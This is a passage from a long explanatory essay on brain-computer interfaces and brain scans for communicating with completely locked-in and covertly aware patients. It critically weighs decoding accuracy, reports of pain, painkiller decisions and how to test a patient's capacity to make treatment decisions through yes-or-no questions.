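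The case also counts against Birbaumer's old theory that intentions die out in complete paralysis, because the man learned a new skill after losing his last means of communication. But he learned it within about four months of that loss. Someone who has been unreachable for years before anyone tries to communicate with them might be different.

His paralysis may not have been complete. His eye recordings still differed between "yes" and "no", but only when the team combined tens of attempts, and not reliably from one session to the next. The researchers accept that finer measurements might have revealed some remaining control. This made little difference to him, since he could not communicate with his family or through the earlier system.

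### How other researchers received the study

The response focused largely on the retractions. Brendan Allison of the University of California San Diego told the New York Times to take the work "with a massive mountain of salt given [Birbaumer's] history". Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting of the University of Freiburg, who knew about the retracted papers, called it "a solid study", and Steven Laureys called it "a game-changer". The DFG said it had not known about the new paper and would look into it.

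Not all of these judges were fully independent. Mrachacz-Kersting took no part in the study but had written a paper with Chaudhary and Birbaumer the year before. Allison pointed out that his own team had already reported yes-or-no communication with completely locked-in patients in 2017, so he had a competing claim.

The new study avoids several of the faults that the DFG found in the old one, although caution was still reasonable. It reports the 91 days that produced no usable message as well as the 44 that did. The software automatically logged the settings and decisions in each session, and the team disclosed that it had lost the data from one tone session and one spelling session. The firing rates and logs are public, so an outside researcher could rerun the decoding and check whether it produces the same letters. This would test every step after the recording, but it would not detect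 invented recordings.

By 2022, three years after the operation, the man's answers had become slower, less reliable and often impossible to make out, according to Jonas Zimmermann of the Wyss Center in Geneva, who was then looking after him. Zimmermann suspected that aging electrodes were the cause but thought replacing them was too risky. Yet in 2024 Birbaumer wrote that the man was still answering questions through the implant and saying that he liked to live. Birbaumer did not say how accurately the implant conveyed his answers by then, so they deserve little weight.

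### Answers through EEG, without surgery

Liu, Racz and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried a similar approach with scalp electrodes, described in *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient* (2025). They worked with a 58-year-old man with ALS who had previously answered questions by moving his eyebrows, eyes or cheek. By March 2024 he had no muscle control left, although no clinician had formally diagnosed him as completely locked-in. He died that September.

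In three training sessions, a voice told him either to "make it noisy", by finding any mental state that strengthened his brain waves at 7–30 cycles per second, or to "make it clean", by letting them settle. The computer learned the difference from these trials. Four sessions of questions followed, in which "noisy" meant "yes" and "clean" meant "no". A high or low tone grew louder as the confidence of the computer's classification increased, and the computer announced a time-out if it could not classify his brain waves within 20 seconds.

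Training the decoder on instructed trials is a strength. Because the training data included no answers to the questions, the decoder could not have learned to detect an automatic reaction to true statements, as the decoders in the 2017 fNIRS study and the EEG trial in the UK and Ireland may have. But a patient who dozed off would probably produce quiet brain waves, which the computer could classify as "no".

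The general-knowledge questions, such as "Does a year have 1000 days?", had known answers. The man did no better than chance in the first and last sessions. In the middle two, he scored above 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no", 0.20 means only 60% accuracy.

From the second session on, the team also asked about his care, and his answers to these questions looked much better. The team asked only 13 of them and scored 12 of his answers as correct. His accuracy was above chance in each of these sessions and perfect in the last.

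However, nobody knew the true answers. After each response, the man's caretaker rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct, so the score measures how often the caretaker found the answers believable. If the man had been guessing, with each answer equally likely to be right or wrong, he would have scored at least 12 out of 13 about once in 600 attempts. But if the caretaker would have found 80% of answers believable regardless of the computer's output, a score that high would occur 23% of the time.

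The design of the questions made sensible results likely. In the later sessions, the questions formed a tree, in which a "no" to "Are you comfortable?" might lead to a question about back pain. In the last session, the man's answers formed a message that he was uncomfortable, had back pain and wanted his lower back massaged. Every part of that message came from questions the caretaker had provided. Random answers would have led to a different but equally sensible message, whereas random choices in a speller produce gibberish.

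In the last session, using the same decoder, he scored at chance on questions with known answers but perfectly on questions whose answers nobody could check. Liu and colleagues suggest that he tried harder when the questions mattered to him. That is plausible, since he may well have been bored by questions such as whether human hearts beat, and the team cut some rounds short when he yawned or seemed to lose interest. Still, the checkable answers have to count for more. Researchers could test the explanation by asking personal questions with known answers, such as whether his daughter was in the room. The caretaker could also write down the expected answers about his care before hearing what the computer decoded.

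The recordings do suggest that he could change his brain waves on request. Activity at 12–30 cycles per second was stronger over several areas when he was supposed to "make it noisy", in both training and question sessions. But even this finding needs a better test, because the researchers cut each trial into overlapping two-second windows and shuffled the windows' labels as if the windows were independent, which can make a chance difference look significant. Shuffling the labels of whole trials would avoid this problem, which resembles the one Spüler found in the fNIRS analysis.

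No later study appears to have achieved a stronger result without surgery. *EEG-Based Framework for Reflexive and Perceptual Assessment in CLIS* (2025) still describes the state of consciousness of completely locked-in patients as uncertain, and its tests were on healthy volunteers.

### Faster implants in people who can still move

Implants work far better in people who keep some movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech had become very hard to understand. As he tries to talk, four electrode grids record from the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turns the signals into text. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, roughly 300 times as fast as the man in the 2022 study.

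Harrell can also rate the system's output, and he judged 92% of the sentences to be at least mostly correct in the end, including about 13% that he had corrected with his gaze or a brain-controlled cursor. A completely locked-in patient would have to give such ratings through the implant being rated.

He still moves his facial muscles as he silently forms words, so his results may not carry over to total paralysis. Decoding inner speech, the words a person only imagines saying, might work for people who cannot move at all. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), three people with impaired speech imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and the computer got 14% to 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested in two of them, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

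The test with the person closest to complete paralysis gave weaker results. In *Decoding intended speech with an intracortical brain-computer interface*, Jude, Haro and colleagues (2026) worked with a locked-in person with ALS who was on a ventilator and had long been unable to speak. They decoded words well above chance, but sentences less accurately than in people who can still make sounds. They doubt that decoding individual speech sounds would be accurate enough for such a person to rely on.

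Imagined eye movements are another possibility, perhaps a natural one given what the man in the 2022 study said he was doing. *Decoding Saccadic Eye Movements from Brain Signals Using an Endovascular Neural Interface* (2025) describes reading eye movements from an implant in a blood vessel, which avoids placing electrodes in brain tissue. However, the participant actually moved their eyes, and the researchers say the method still needs testing in a completely locked-in patient.

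It may be easier to start before all movement is gone. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes one person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years. According to *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, the implant at first supplemented other methods and eventually became the person's only means of communication. A patient who starts early can learn the system and confirm that it works while they can still answer another way.

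As of late 2026, there appears to be no published case of a speech implant in a completely locked-in patient, or of any communication implant in a brain-injured patient with covert awareness. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviewed implant studies whose participants had ALS, a brainstem stroke or a spinal cord injury, conditions that can leave language and memory largely intact. Damage to the language areas could deprive a speech decoder of the signals it needs. Consent is also an obstacle. The man in the 2022 study used his eyes to agree to surgery, but a patient with cognitive motor dissociation could agree only through a scanner or EEG, and nobody has yet shown that either is reliable enough for a decision about brain surgery.

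## Asking patients whether they are in pain

The best-known answer about pain came from Scott Routley, a Canadian physics graduate whose car collided with a police cruiser in December 1999. BBC News' *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* reports that no examination in the next 12 years found any sign of awareness. His parents thought he answered them by lifting a thumb or moving his eyes, but the medical staff never accepted this. *New research raises the unsettling possibility…*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, reports that Owen heard about the disagreement from a clinician and scanned Routley in February 2012.

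When asked, Routley imagined playing tennis and walking around his house, and he then used the two tasks to answer yes-or-no questions. *The Ethics of Consciousness Hunting* (Nautilus, 2018), an essay by the philosopher Mackenzie Graham, lists the questions with known answers. Routley correctly answered that his name was Scott, not Mike, that he was in a hospital, not a supermarket, and that the year was 2012, not 1999. He also correctly identified his personal care worker.

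The last two topics are the most informative. His accident happened in the final days of 1999, so if he had learned nothing since, he might well have thought it was still 1999. He had also met the care worker only after his injury. These answers suggest that he was forming new memories and had some idea of how much time had passed.

That makes at least seven correct answers, which someone guessing would give about once in 128 attempts. The calculation used for other perfect scores would put the lower bound on the channel's accuracy at 65%. But the essay doesn't give the number of scans that produced a wrong answer or no response, so the true record may be worse.

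### The answer about pain

In June 2012, while the BBC was filming, Owen asked Routley whether he was in pain. According to East Idaho News' *Man in Supposed Vegetative State Communicates*, imagining walking through his home meant "yes" and imagining playing tennis meant "no". The scan indicated that he was imagining tennis, so the decoded answer was that he was not in pain. Routley also answered, at some point, that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

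Nautilus gives the opposite code, with tennis for "yes". Under that code, the same scan would have meant that Routley was in pain. The team may have changed the code between sessions, and Routley could then have slipped back into the old one. Before relying on the pain answer, the team would need to ask a few questions with known answers in the same session and code. Earlier exercises had included suitable questions, such as whether the sky is blue and whether it is yellow.

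It is unclear how many times Owen repeated the pain question. He told BBC News that the team had scanned Routley several times, but he was talking about the questions in general.

The BBC made the answer public on November 13, 2012, in a Panorama documentary called *The Mind Reader: Unlocking My Voice*. Mole's *An “Unconscious” Man Talks* reported it in The Scientist that week and credited BBC News. Naci and Owen's peer-reviewed study came out nine months later. Maclean's identifies Routley as a participant, which makes him the man in the study who answered four questions about his name and whereabouts by counting words. Those answers support the claim that he could communicate, but he gave them with a different code, and none was about pain. There appears to be no peer-reviewed report of the pain answer itself.

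A journal article would normally report the number of scans, the strength of the signal, the rule for counting a scan as no response, and what the analysts knew. Nobody could know the right answer to the question about pain, but everyone involved presumably hoped for "no", and Routley's parents were waiting in the next room. A colleague who had the scan and the code for yes and no, but didn't know the question, could have decoded the answer without being influenced by that hope.

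Turner-Stokes and colleagues objected to the documentary for another reason, complaining in the British Medical Journal that it did not clearly distinguish the vegetative state from the minimally conscious state, as Discover's *a scuffle in the coma ward* recounts. Owen and Bryan Young, Routley's neurologist, replied with two BBC journalists in *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states* (Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues, 2013). Routley himself was hard to classify, because Young was convinced that he was aware but bedside examinations after the scans still pointed to a vegetative state. His behavior therefore offered no accepted way to check the answer, whereas eye movements had provided one for the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Routley died in September 2013.

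### What a decoded "no" means

If the decoding was right and Routley meant "no", he was free of pain for the few minutes he lay still in the scanner. Many people who spend years in bed have stiff joints, muscle spasms or pressure sores, which may hurt mainly when someone turns or washes them. Asking "Does it hurt when the nurses turn you?" would be more useful, although the patient would have to remember the last time. Light sensors or EEG could let staff ask right after turning the patient. A patient may also be comfortable because a painkiller is working, in which case "no" is a reason to continue it.

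The word "pain" is also ambiguous. In TED's *The science that helps vegetative patients communicate with loved ones* (2015), Owen says that such patients experience "emotional pain". A grieving patient might truthfully answer "yes" and get a drug meant for an injury. Another might use the word only for injuries and answer "no" despite being thirsty, nauseous or itchy. Separate questions would help, such as "Does any part of your body hurt?", "Are you uncomfortable?" and "Are you upset?"

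After a patient answers "yes", doctors still don't know where the pain is or how bad it is, and finding out takes time. Three yes-or-no questions can identify one of eight parts of the body, and four more can identify a rating from 0 to 10. At five minutes each, the seven questions take 35 minutes. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all seven will be right only 48% of the time. Graham writes in Nautilus that patients have needed about an hour for five questions and were then exhausted, so most could not finish all seven in one session. It seems better to examine the patient first, ask about the most likely source of pain, treat it and then ask whether the treatment helped.

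Severe pain can also prevent a patient from answering, which biases the results even if every readable answer is correct. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 are in pain. If half of those 30 and 90% of the others give readable answers, only 15 of the 78 answers (19%) will report pain.

| | In pain | Not in pain | Share in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Gave a readable answer | 15 | 63 | 19% |
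| Gave no response | 15 | 7 | 68% |

A study that reported only the readable answers would find pain in 19% of patients when the true figure was 30%. More than two-thirds of the patients without readable answers would be in pain. So when a patient who usually answers well gives no response to a question about pain, staff should look for a cause of pain before assuming the patient is asleep.

### Deciding whether to give painkillers

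Owen told East Idaho News that the stakes were high and that he "wouldn't want to be deciding that Scott isn't in pain" if he might be wrong. But every channel produces some errors, so doctors need a way to decide despite them.

Here is another invented example. From a patient's injuries and a physical examination, a doctor puts the chance of pain at 30%. The channel is equally accurate for "yes" and "no", and the decoded answer is "no". If the channel is 80% accurate, the chance of a false "no" from a patient in pain is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance of a true "no" is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Bayes' rule then gives

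P(pain | decoded no) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56) ≈ 10%

At 95% accuracy the same calculation gives 0.015 / 0.68, or about 2%.

Whether 10% is low enough to withhold painkillers depends on the harm of each mistake. Let U be the harm of leaving pain untreated and D the harm of giving drugs to someone who doesn't need them. If p is the chance of pain, withholding the drugs has an expected harm of pU and giving them has an expected harm of (1 − p)D. Treatment is therefore the better choice when

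p > D / (U + D)

| Untreated pain compared with needless drugs | Treat if the chance of pain is above | Before asking (30%) | After a "no" at 80% accuracy (10%) | After a "no" at 95% accuracy (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 33% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 5 times as bad | 17% | Treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |
| 20 times as bad | 5% | Treat | Treat | Don't treat |
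| 60 times as bad | 1.6% | Treat | Treat | Treat |

A decoded "no" can justify stopping one painkiller but not another. Paracetamol does little harm at ordinary doses, so a doctor might reasonably give it regardless of the answer, and then there is little reason to use a scan to ask. The answer and its accuracy matter more with strong opioids, which can slow breathing and cause drowsiness, a serious problem for a patient who can communicate only by concentrating.

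In the first row, the doctor would not treat the patient without an answer, so only a "yes" would change the decision. It would do so because, even at 80% accuracy, a "yes" raises the chance of pain from 30% to 63%.

If the errors are independent, two decoded "no" answers at 80% accuracy leave a chance of just under 3% that the patient is in pain, which is close to the result of a single "no" at 95% accuracy.

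Routley's seven correct answers could have come from a method that was only 65% accurate. At that accuracy, a "no" would lower a 30% chance of pain only to 19%, and a doctor who considered untreated pain five times as bad as unnecessary drugs should still treat the patient for pain. The 65% figure is a cautious estimate, but it shows why doctors should not stop looking for pain because of a decoded "no" alone.

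A doctor can also give the patient a painkiller and ask again, but this works only if the patient can still answer. If a patient answers "yes" before the dose and an opioid then makes them too drowsy to imagine anything, staff could easily mistake the lack of response for relief.

### Whether these patients can feel pain

All of this assumes that the patient can feel pain. Doctors have generally believed that vegetative patients cannot, and Graham (2018), in *Can they Feel?*, asks whether that belief should extend to patients with cognitive motor dissociation. He starts from the idea that pain has two parts. The sensory part is a feeling with a certain location and strength. The affective part is the unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop.

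Pain has a sensory part and an affective part, which is how unpleasant it feels, and partly separate brain networks support them. The sensory network runs through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch, and to the back of the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The affective network includes the front of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex. The two parts usually occur together, but some people report that they feel pain and do not mind it. Graham argues that physical pain makes a person suffer only through its affective part, which therefore matters most for well-being. By that reasoning, "Do you want it to stop?" may be a better question than "Are you in pain?"

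The evidence about pain in vegetative patients comes mostly from PET studies. In one, Steven Laureys and colleagues gave strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arm of 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people. Overall, the patients' brains used about 40% as much energy as normal. The shocks activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex in every patient, but activity did not spread further, and these areas seemed disconnected from the frontal and parietal regions that researchers associate with awareness. Kassubek and colleagues studied seven patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen and did find activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, but again without connections to the frontal and parietal regions. Graham accepts the usual conclusion that such patients probably do not consciously feel pain.

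A grimace or a faster heartbeat doesn't prove that a patient feels pain, because both can be reflexes. The PET studies chose patients by their behavior, but Graham himself cites findings that 17–19% of patients diagnosed as vegetative can follow commands in a scanner. At that rate, two or three of Laureys's 15 patients might have been covertly aware, and the group average could have hidden a different response in them.

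The argument from disconnection is much weaker for patients who can answer questions, because someone who understands a question, recalls a fact and keeps up a mental task for half a minute must have frontal regions that still work with other regions. Graham concludes that patients with cognitive motor dissociation probably can feel pain. He treats activity in the affective network as good but not conclusive evidence that a patient finds something unpleasant.

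That activity seems to be weaker evidence of pain than he suggests. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex also respond to other things that grab attention, such as a sudden loud noise, so activity there after a shock may show only that the patient noticed it. A patient can also be aware without every pain pathway working normally. Someone with an injured spinal cord can be fully conscious and feel nothing in a broken leg. Damage to the thalamus can cause constant pain in a healthy arm. The conclusion is reasonable for these patients as a group, but staff would still have to investigate each one.

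Graham also writes that people cannot be mistaken about being in pain, because anyone who feels pain is in pain. Even if that is true, a decoded answer can still be wrong, and so can a patient's memory of yesterday's pain.

### The duty to make patients comfortable

The ethical argument came out of a research project whose members included Owen and Graham. Weijer, Peterson and colleagues described the project in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* (2014). In a later paper from the project, *An Ethics of Welfare for Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative With Covert Awareness* (2015), Graham and colleagues argued that life can go better or worse for these patients, even if they cannot show it, and that others should protect their welfare.

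In 2018 Graham developed the argument for pain and pleasure. People who think their own suffering gives others a reason not to hurt them have to accept that someone else's suffering gives them the same kind of reason. This applies to any patient who can suffer, whether or not the patient counts as a "person" in the philosophical sense, a question that has taken up much of the debate about these patients. Pain and pleasure are also a practical place to start, because a nurse can treat pain or put on music but cannot easily give a patient a career or a close friendship.

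Graham adds that carers should treat these patients as able to feel pain and pleasure even without conclusive evidence. This is easy to accept for gentle handling, which does little harm if the patient turns out to feel nothing. Strong drugs, however, have side effects whether or not the patient was in pain. Graham's principle is a good reason to look for pain and ask about it, but it doesn't determine which drug to give.

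Applying the rule to pleasure is also complicated, because carers have to guess what a patient enjoys. Owen told Maclean's that patients who recover complain most about having had no control over little things, such as a relative who leaves hockey on the television for 12 hours a day. This would not harm an unaware patient, but an aware one might find it almost unbearable. Routley answered that he liked hockey, but carers could not know from that answer how much of it he wanted, or whether he would rather have heard *The Phantom of the Opera*, which his parents said he loved.

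Brain scans can give hints about what a patient is following even when no one asks questions. Lorina Naci showed a short Alfred Hitchcock film to Jeff Tremblay, whose diagnosis for over a decade had been a vegetative state. His brain activity rose and fell with the plot much as it did in healthy viewers. According to Nautilus, this showed that he was conscious. It suggests that he could follow the film, but it doesn't show whether he liked it.

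### Questions about comfort, preferences and hunger

Owen told BBC News that researchers could ask patients about their entertainment and when they would like carers to wash and feed them. These questions suit a slow and imperfect way of communicating. A preference for washing in the evening is likely to last longer than a headache, so researchers can repeat the question over several visits and expect the same answer. A mistake does little harm, and staff can reverse it the following week. Staff can also act on these answers more easily than on a "yes" to having a good quality of life, the kind of answer reported in the retracted study of people with ALS.

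The wording of the question still matters. Almost anyone would be inclined to answer "yes" to "Do you like music?", whereas staff can act on the answer to "Would you like the music off in the afternoon?"

Some of these answers can be partly checked. Staff know when a tube-fed patient was last fed, so they could ask about hunger at random times before and after meals. Hunger varies, so no single answer could count as wrong, but a patient who reported hunger mostly before meals would be giving believable answers about a bodily feeling. A team could do the same with pain by asking before and after a scheduled dose of painkiller, without telling the person who decodes the answers which ones came before the dose.

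In the 2026 Columbia study, unresponsive patients in intensive care tried to control a tone through EEG. Participants and families wanted the system to detect pain, hunger and awareness, and suggested using a loved one's voice, according to Healthcare in Europe. Jan Claassen said the goal was to let patients tell doctors and relatives whether they were in pain or hungry.

"Detecting pain" could mean that a system lets the patient report pain by deliberately changing the tone, or that it looks for brain activity associated with pain without the patient doing anything. The second approach would include patients too confused or too badly hurt to answer, but it would have the same weakness as Graham's argument from brain activity, and it could not respect a patient's wish to keep the pain private.

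Routley's answer covered only a few minutes in June. Letting patients report pain at any time would solve that problem, but it could cause too many false alarms. If a computer checked for a signal every minute and wrongly found one 1% of the time, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and nurses would soon stop trusting it. It could instead respond to each signal by asking "Are you in pain?" and call a nurse only if it decoded a "yes". If it wrongly decoded a "yes" after 10% of false alarms, only one or two a day would reach the nurse. But a patient in too much pain to answer the question would then get no help, so someone should also check on a patient who signals and then gives no response.

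## Asking patients what treatment they want

When a patient reports pain, staff can weigh the report against everything else they know and then decide what to do. But doctors generally have to accept a refusal of treatment from an adult who is able to make that decision, even if they think the patient is making a mistake.

The law normally presumes that adults can decide for themselves unless there is reason to doubt it. A severe brain injury is such a reason, so doctors have to assess the patient's decision-making capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Nautilus gives the example of a patient who can choose what to wear but not whether to take medication.

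### The usual test of capacity

The leading test, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), is a structured interview that takes 15 to 20 minutes. It covers four abilities, according to *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity After Severe Brain Injury* (Peterson, 2016).

| Ability | Typical interview question | What a yes-or-no channel can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the facts | "Explain in your own words…" | Check whether the patient can tell true statements from false ones |
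| Appreciating that the facts apply to oneself | "Do you believe you have these symptoms?" | Ask the same question, but not the reason for the answer |
| Reasoning about the options | "Why do you think this treatment is better than others?" | Suggest reasons for the patient to accept or reject |
| Expressing a choice | "What is your decision?" | Offer one option at a time |

A yes-or-no channel suits the last ability best. It can also test understanding, but less thoroughly than an interview, because recognizing a true statement is easier than explaining a treatment.

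Appreciation is harder to test. After a stroke, some people deny that their own arm belongs to them, and no proof changes their minds. Such a person could fully understand a treatment for paralyzed arms without believing that it applied to them. If a patient in a scanner answered "no" to "Do you have difficulty moving your arm?", the cause could be this kind of delusion, a misheard question or a decoding error. In an interview, a patient who disagrees with the diagnosis can still get full marks by giving a sensible reason, such as having heard something else from another doctor.

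Reasoning is the hardest ability to test with yes-or-no questions. In a spoken interview, the assessor listens for whether the patient can compare the treatments, foresee how each would affect daily life and give reasons that fit the choice. These reasons can show that an unusual decision makes sense for that patient. With yes-or-no questions, the assessor has to think of the reasons, and the patient can only agree or disagree with them.

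Interviews have weaknesses too. Peterson cites a study by Tan and colleagues of people with anorexia nervosa who described their condition with insight and met the usual standard, although the illness had distorted the values behind their decisions. The MacCAT-T also has no pass mark. A clinician judges whether the scores are good enough for the decision at hand, so it would be unfair to require an exact pass mark for a test in a scanner.

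### Ten questions about physiotherapy

In 2013 Peterson, Owen and several colleagues proposed using fMRI to assess decision-making capacity in patients who could already answer questions that way. Peterson developed the idea in his thesis. Doctors would first review what earlier scans had shown about the patient's language, memory and attention. The patient would then hear a short recording about a medical choice, once in full and once in five parts, with yes-or-no questions after each part. Eight questions would test understanding and appreciation, and two would ask for the choice itself. Hearing each question right after the relevant part should help a patient with a poor memory.

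In Peterson's first example, the patient can have physiotherapy with David twice a week for two hours or with Sue four times a week for one hour. The questions include "Is physiotherapy recommended?" and "If you do not have physiotherapy, will the pain go away?" The correct answer is "yes" for four of the first eight questions and "no" for the other four, and someone guessing would get all eight right once in 256 attempts on average.

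In the second example, the patient is asked whether they want to join a trial of amantadine, a drug that may speed recovery from brain injury. The questions are less balanced, since six of the eight have the answer "yes". But the final pair would reveal a patient who always answered "yes", because they would agree both to join the trial and to stay out of it.

Some of the questions don't test what Peterson wants them to. He lists "If you have physiotherapy twice weekly, will it be with David?" as a question about appreciation, but a patient can answer it by remembering a sentence from the recording, without believing that David will be coming to treat *them*. "Are these sessions for you?" would come closer to testing that belief.

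Ten questions may also be too many for one visit. Peterson estimates that a patient could answer ten in an hour by counting words, but he bases this on healthy volunteers. Researchers using imagined tennis and walking had asked at most six in an hour. Peterson noted in 2016 that experts still had to validate the method and that someone had to try it in a scanner. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published case in which a doctor used answers decoded from a scan to find that a patient had capacity.

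### Whether an interface can replace a conversation

Ralf Jox stated his objection in the title of his published reply, *Interface Cannot Replace Interlocution* (2013). Interlocution means conversation. In a conversation about treatment, both people can ask questions, and a patient who doesn't know what the treatment is can say so and have the doctor explain it again. Peterson accepts that this can't happen in a scanner. Careful analysis of the scans takes at least a day, so the team can't adapt its next question to the last answer.

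But doctors can assess capacity with yes-or-no answers alone. Peterson cites a 1997 case in which McMillan assessed a patient with a severe brain injury who answered with a hand-held buzzer. With a buzzer, a doctor can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, notice a contradiction and go back to it. Jox's objection is strongest against a method that takes five minutes to collect each answer and a day to interpret it. A faster and equally accurate method would address much of the objection, although the patient still couldn't raise a worry that nobody had thought to ask about.

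*On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging* (2020) argues that even with better technology, brain scans may be unable to replace what people intentionally assert. This is a good reason not to infer a treatment preference from, for example, the brain's reaction to the word "operation". The argument is weaker against the tennis-and-house code, because a patient who imagines tennis to say "yes" is intentionally asserting something.

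Hardcastle and Stewart, also writing in 2013, point out that depression, fear and poor sleep can change from day to day, and capacity may change with them. Peterson answers that a decision stays valid if the person later loses capacity, as it does when a healthy person decides something and then has an accident. That is true, but the doctors must first know that the patient had capacity on the day of the scan. A patient who is never scanned again also has no way to tell anyone that they have changed their mind.

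Other critics worry that an injury may have changed the patient's values. Such a change is poor evidence of incapacity, because many people who become disabled come to enjoy things they once thought unimportant. Patients who had adapted would fail a test that required them to want what they wanted before the injury.

The more serious problem is that Peterson's questions cannot test reasoning, as he concedes. He relies on a remark by Grisso and Appelbaum, who developed the MacCAT-T, that the usual rules may have to be "slightly modified" for patients who can answer only yes or no, but leaving out one of the four abilities seems a larger change than that.

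To fill the gap, Peterson suggests a "medical trustee", usually a close relative, who helps the patient decide and explains the patient's choices. In his example, a woman chooses a religious care home over a secular one with a better reputation. Her mother explains that she is deeply religious, and the team later asks the woman whether that was her reason.

A single "yes" to a reason someone else supplied is weak support for the mother's explanation, though it may well be right. The team could also ask about reasons nobody thinks the woman has, such as a preference for the home's garden. If she rejected those and accepted the religious one, the explanation would be more convincing. Without such a check, the trustee could be doing the patient's reasoning for her, much as Rom Houben's helpers did his writing.

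The proposal is still a good way to let patients choose between options their doctors already consider acceptable. But staff could honor a preference for Sue over David without first establishing that the patient has capacity. The missing evidence about reasoning is harder to overlook for decisions where capacity matters more, such as joining a drug trial.

### A reasoning test in the scanner

Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012) tested a simpler kind of reasoning in *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*. They scanned a 45-year-old man with severe frontal lobe damage two and a half years after a car hit him. On 9 of 11 assessment days, examiners saw only signs of a vegetative state. On the other two, they saw possible responses that they could not reliably reproduce.

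The man heard sentences about the order of a face and a house and had to imagine whichever was in front. The answer was the face for "The face precedes the house" and the house for "The face is not followed by the house." He had ten seconds to work out and imagine each answer, then ten seconds to rest. In other trials, used as a localizer, he simply heard which object to imagine.

The sentences used "precedes" or "follows", in the active or passive voice, with or without "not". Someone who always imagined the last object mentioned would therefore be right only half the time. To do better, the man had to use the grammar of the sentence.

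At three of the four levels of difficulty, his brain activity differed in the expected direction between problems with the answer "house" and those with the answer "face". The exception was the hardest level, where about one in seven healthy young volunteers also did no better than chance. The result is impressive for someone with so much frontal damage. But there were only 16 problems, four at each level, and the analysis compared average activity, so it doesn't show how many he solved.

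Other scans and EEG tests had shown that his brain responded to sound, but not that he understood speech. Under Peterson's plan, doctors could use results like these to exclude a patient from further testing, and they might have excluded this man. It seems safer to count good results on such tests in a patient's favor but continue the assessment after poor ones.

Hampshire and colleagues say that researchers would need to show that a patient can draw logical conclusions before asking the patient about long-term care. Making a treatment decision requires much more than passing their test, in which each problem involves two objects, takes ten seconds and has one right answer. The outcomes of a treatment are uncertain, and a patient can't use a logical rule to decide how much each one matters.

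In the study's pilot test, healthy people took longer and made more errors on sentences with "not". Peterson's amantadine example also uses negative wording in the question "Does amantadine have no side effects?", which a patient who understands the drug could still get wrong. "Can amantadine make you feel sick?" would be better.

### Two decisions, question by question

An invented example shows how much scanning a modest choice would take. A patient has two long physiotherapy sessions a week and could switch to four short ones, which would leave her less stiff but take up more of her days. The team avoids the word "not" and asks each question twice, rewording it the second time so that a consistent patient would give the opposite answer.

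| What it tests | Question | Reversed form |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Does the new plan have more sessions? | Does the new plan have fewer sessions? |
| Understanding | Would the new plan leave you less stiff? | Would the new plan leave you stiffer? |
| Appreciation | Are these sessions for you? | Are these sessions for someone else? |
| Reasoning | Does less stiffness matter more to you than free days? | Do free days matter more to you than less stiffness? |
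| Choice | Do you want the new plan? | Do you want to keep the old plan? |

At five minutes each, the ten questions take 50 minutes. If the patient can manage six questions in a session, as many as the 2010 team asked Patient 23, she needs two sessions. Each session also includes ten minutes of localizer scans, which brings the total to 70 minutes. The team can use the question about reasoning to check whether her priorities fit her choice, but not to discover a priority that nobody mentioned.

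Even a fully capable patient may seem to contradict herself. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the two answers in a pair will disagree 18% of the time, and there is a 63% chance of a disagreement in at least one of the five pairs. Each pair the team has to repeat adds ten minutes.

A patient may instead want to refuse life support. Many people with long-standing brain injuries breathe without a machine but depend on a feeding tube, so the decision here is whether to stop tube feeding. The team can check the answers in the first six rows.

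| What it tests | Question | Reversed form |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Does the tube give you food and water? | Can you eat enough without the tube? |
| Understanding | Would you die if we stopped the feeding? | Would you go on living if we stopped the feeding? |
| Understanding | Would we treat any discomfort? | Would we leave discomfort untreated? |
| Understanding | Can you take more time to decide? | Must you decide today? |
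| Understanding | Do your doctors expect you to stay unable to speak? | Do your doctors expect you to speak again? |
| Appreciation | Are we talking about your own tube? | Are we talking about another patient's tube? |
| Reasoning | Would you choose to live if we could stop your pain? | Would you choose to die even if we could stop your pain? |
| Reasoning | Would you choose to live if you could talk like this every week? | Would you choose to die even if you could talk like this every week? |
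| Reasoning | Are you thinking mainly of your family? | Are you thinking mainly of yourself? |
| Free choice | Is this your own idea? | Has someone pressed you to say this? |
| Mood | Are you sad most days? | Are you content most days? |
| Choice | Do you want us to stop the feeding? | Do you want us to keep feeding you? |

These 24 questions take two hours of scanning. The team asks them on three occasions, several weeks apart, because nobody should act on answers from a single bad week. That makes 72 questions, or six hours. At six questions a session, the patient needs 12 sessions, and the localizer scans for those sessions add two more hours. The total is eight hours, nearly seven times the scanning needed to ask about physiotherapy.

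If all 36 answers that the team could check were correct, and the repeated questions counted as independent tests, the lower bound on the channel's accuracy would be 92%. But even a channel that is right 95% of the time would produce 36 correct answers in a row only about 16% of the time, so the team would probably have to repeat some questions.

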